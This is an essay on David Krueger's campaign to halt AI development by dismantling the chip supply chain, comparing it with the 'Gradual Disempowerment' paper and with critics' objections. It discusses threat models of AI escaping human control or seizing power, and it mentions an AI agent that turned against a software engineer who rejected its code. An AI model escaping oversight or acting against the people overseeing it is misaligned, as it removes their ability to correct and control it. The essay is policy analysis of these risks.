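Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can get through the danger by anticipating it, "carefully moderating the growth of influence from AI" and strengthening human influence. AI's influence depends on what people hand over to it as well as on how capable it is, so moderating that influence need not mean slowing development. They also say that prevention will take international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which is compatible with a pause but doesn't imply one. The closest they come to discussing a slowdown in AI development is a quotation from Andrew Critch and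 Stuart Russell, who imagined a future in which humanity never agreed on when, or how much, to slow technology down.

### What Krueger proposes

Krueger is a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal. In 2023 he initiated a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. He then joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute but soon left. He told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that the institute's research and testing were inadequate for the risk and that the job kept him from speaking to the public.

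By November 2025 he had started a nonprofit called Evitable, as in "not inevitable". Evitable aims to end the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people in every area. It planned to spend part of 2026 making AI a prominent issue in the US midterm elections, hoping they would serve as a referendum on whether AI development should continue.

In *Stop AI*, a post from April 2026, Krueger divides plans into those for staying in control of AI as it becomes superhuman and those for keeping it from becoming that powerful. He thinks a few plans for staying in control might work, but none is reliable. He takes the uncertainty about whether the worst will happen as a reason to stop.

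His method is to remove the hardware. He explains in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* that AI progress depends on huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, using lenses from the German company Zeiss. Most finished chips sit in data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

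Under an international agreement, governments would close the factories and get rid of the chips. They could compensate the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unaccounted-for chips. Countries would check one another's compliance and might have to monitor former industry workers. Phones and laptops would remain. Krueger thinks consumers would give up little apart from AI itself.

Krueger's plan is meant to slow AI development, to give time to work out the technical and social questions that AI raises. It would also reverse adoption, because without the data centres, firms and governments would have to stop using much of the AI they already have.

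In testimony to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, Krueger rejected the argument that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, saying governments could cut off the means of building it because the supply chain is so concentrated. He sees the United States as the main obstacle to an agreement, since it is ahead and racing hard. His argument counters the claim that nobody could stop China, but it gives less reason to think China would agree to stop, and his plan needs China's cooperation to check for hidden chips and factories.

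### Why he thinks stopping is easier than regulating

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger argues that a halt is more realistic than regulation. Many people who worry about AI think the opposite and favour regulation. If the United States and China agreed to allow only certain kinds of AI work, each would need to know where the other's chips were, which would get harder as factories kept making more. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to decide whether the Americans had lost it or were using it in secret.

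The two governments must also agree on what the chips may do. They could let existing models run and forbid further training. But engineers can make a model more powerful without training it further, for example by giving it better tools, and users might split a forbidden task into permitted pieces. A more flexible agreement would need safety standards. Krueger says no set of tests can show that an AI system will not go rogue, and each country would prefer tests that favoured its own systems.

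One side might also break the agreement. A country with working data centres could adapt an existing model for a forbidden use within days. If the chips and factories were gone, it would first have to rebuild the industry, which Krueger thinks would probably give other countries years to negotiate.

Krueger concludes that people who want international governance of AI have three coherent positions: that no international regulation would appreciably slow AI, that both a halt and subtler rules would work, or that only a halt would reduce the risk enough. He thinks the last is most likely right.

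A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* pointed out that Krueger sets politics aside when he judges how hard a halt would be, yet counts governments' temptation to cheat against regulation. Krueger called this a good point and suggested imagining a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but doesn't control how people behave afterwards. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also limits his conclusion to enforcement. A halt could be easier to police than regulation but much harder to get adopted, so someone could accept his conclusion and still prefer regulation.

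David Manheim, who largely agrees with Krueger, objected to setting the two approaches against each other. In *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, he argues that domestic law suits harms such as fraud and discrimination, while a race between great powers calls for a treaty. Krueger replied that he had not meant to set them against each other. He thinks any regulation that would significantly slow development or deployment probably requires a halt first, because countries could then regulate as they liked without worrying so much about falling behind.

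This reply connects his campaign to "Gradual Disempowerment". The paper's limits on AI are stopgaps, partly because countries that adopt them may fall behind. If nobody could build more powerful AI, a government that insisted on human judges or taxed automation would be at less of a disadvantage.

### Gradual disempowerment or rogue AI?

Krueger usually puts AI escaping human control first. Krueger's (2026) Fortune article, *Rogue AI is already here*, begins with an AI agent whose code a software engineer had rejected. Before the Canadian committee, he spoke mainly about extinction and researchers' inability to control superintelligence or show that it is safe. He then added that, even if companies kept control, AI would replace people throughout society and make political decisions too quickly for people to take part.

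He sees these dangers as connected, however. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that extinction could come quickly through rogue AI or slowly through gradual disempowerment. In *Ten different ways of thinking about Gradual Disempowerment*, he puts them on a spectrum, from AI suddenly seizing power to people gradually handing it over. He thinks one of the most likely outcomes combines them. Competition would push people to delegate more to AI, a social pressure he summed up to Mattila as "adopt or die". Meanwhile, companies would race towards superintelligence and ignore the warning signs until a rogue system emerged.

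Solving the control problem would therefore not satisfy him. In *Stop AI* he says that AI taking everyone's jobs, or concentrating power in a few hands, would be reason enough to stop even without a risk of extinction. Evitable's case for a halt also includes catastrophes caused by gradual disempowerment. But the urgency comes mostly from superintelligence, which he told the Canadian committee was about five years away.

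### Where the other five stand

Douglas leaves the question open. He wrote in 2025 that people should at least consider whether the best future is one in which nobody ever builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks). Yet he suspects that people will need early AGI to work out how to align a whole society. Krueger's plan would remove the hardware for it. Douglas also sees trade-offs in any attempt to control the race. For example, he guesses that moving all development into one national laboratory would ease competition but might make a coup more likely.

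Duvenaud is at least as pessimistic as Krueger. He has estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But he wants better forecasts to justify major sacrifices, and a halt would involve very large ones, so his support might depend on what the forecasts showed. He also fears excessive government control, which gives him a reason to be wary of the powers a halt would require.

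Kulveit, Ammann and Turan co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", which calls for moderating AI's influence, but this doesn't commit them to supporting or opposing a halt to AI development. Krueger, another co-author, later campaigned for a halt, so co-authoring the paper is a poor guide to what any of them think about how fast AI should be developed.

### Would a halt pass the paper's own tests?

The limits on AI that "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes would work only if they were widely adopted and not burdensome enough to be worth evading. The halt Krueger proposes would be more burdensome than any of them.

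A proposal to close the chip industry has a better chance of being adopted than it first appears, because a handful of governments could do it, whereas every country would have to collect its own levy on automated work. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join.

Krueger would prevent evasion by removing the means, since the temptation would remain. Some readers of his and Manheim's posts doubt this would work. One said that a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt, had no way to catch training spread across many places, even though it would cover as little computing power as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Another argued that a pause would leave development to secret projects and rogue actors, while compulsory safety testing would keep it with companies that regulators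 can see. Krueger himself says his plan becomes less effective over time, as chip-making technology spreads and models that anyone can download improve.

A narrower pause, which stopped training but left existing systems running, would have another weakness, since by Krueger's own account it would not prevent gradual disempowerment. He writes that the underlying process can happen "even with stupid AI", and that one could argue it is already happening through advertising, corporate media and money in politics. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence through many small changes, without any single transformative advance.

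Removing the data centres would do more, because many of the systems now replacing people would have nothing to run on. Governments would still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so the implicit alignment that comes from needing people would survive. The paper's taxes and subsidies cannot ensure this. Some AI would remain, because people can run smaller models on their own computers.

Enforcement could also concentrate power. Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, objected that Krueger's plan would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that policing can do harm well beyond its target, and gives the example of the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids in the United States and drug cartels in Mexico.

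Krueger replies that the alternatives would need more policing. When Mattila suggested a law to keep humans in the loop, Krueger said it would take unprecedented surveillance, because AI is software that people can run at home. He says that monitoring chip factories and their former workers would require nothing close to mass surveillance. He also fears that if governments wait, they will end up spying on everyone, or bombing data centres in a panic after a disaster.

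The comparison favours Krueger as long as dangerous AI needs rare hardware. If dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers, enforcing his ban would require the same home surveillance he objects to. His answer to the worry about state power therefore depends on governments acting early.

### Will people resist anyway?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, argues that gradual scenarios underestimate social resistance. Mattila similarly told Krueger that people are very good at delaying new technology, even against their own interests. He mentioned the billion people living in abject poverty and North Korea's isolation.

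Krueger agreed that many people would not adopt AI, including in rich countries, but said they would lose power to those who did. The adopters would not really hold that power either, because they would have gained it by letting AI make their decisions. This argument works well for a village or company that refuses AI on its own, but it doesn't address resistance organised well enough to change the law for everyone.

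Krueger is counting on that kind of resistance. In *AI is not inevitable*, he calls Evitable "a bold bet that society will reject AI". He expects many people to object to losing their jobs and their relevance, whether or not they fear extinction. He sees only a narrow gap between a public too unconcerned to do anything substantial about AI and one so upset that getting rid of advanced chips looks moderate. So he can accept much of the critics' point about resistance, but he disagrees with anyone who expects it to succeed without a deliberate campaign.

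Krueger also writes in *AI is not inevitable* that polls show most people don't want superintelligence. He thinks they either don't realise how bad the situation is or feel they can do nothing about it. But someone who opposes superintelligence may still be unwilling to give up the AI they use at work, or to pay for closing the factories that make AI chips.
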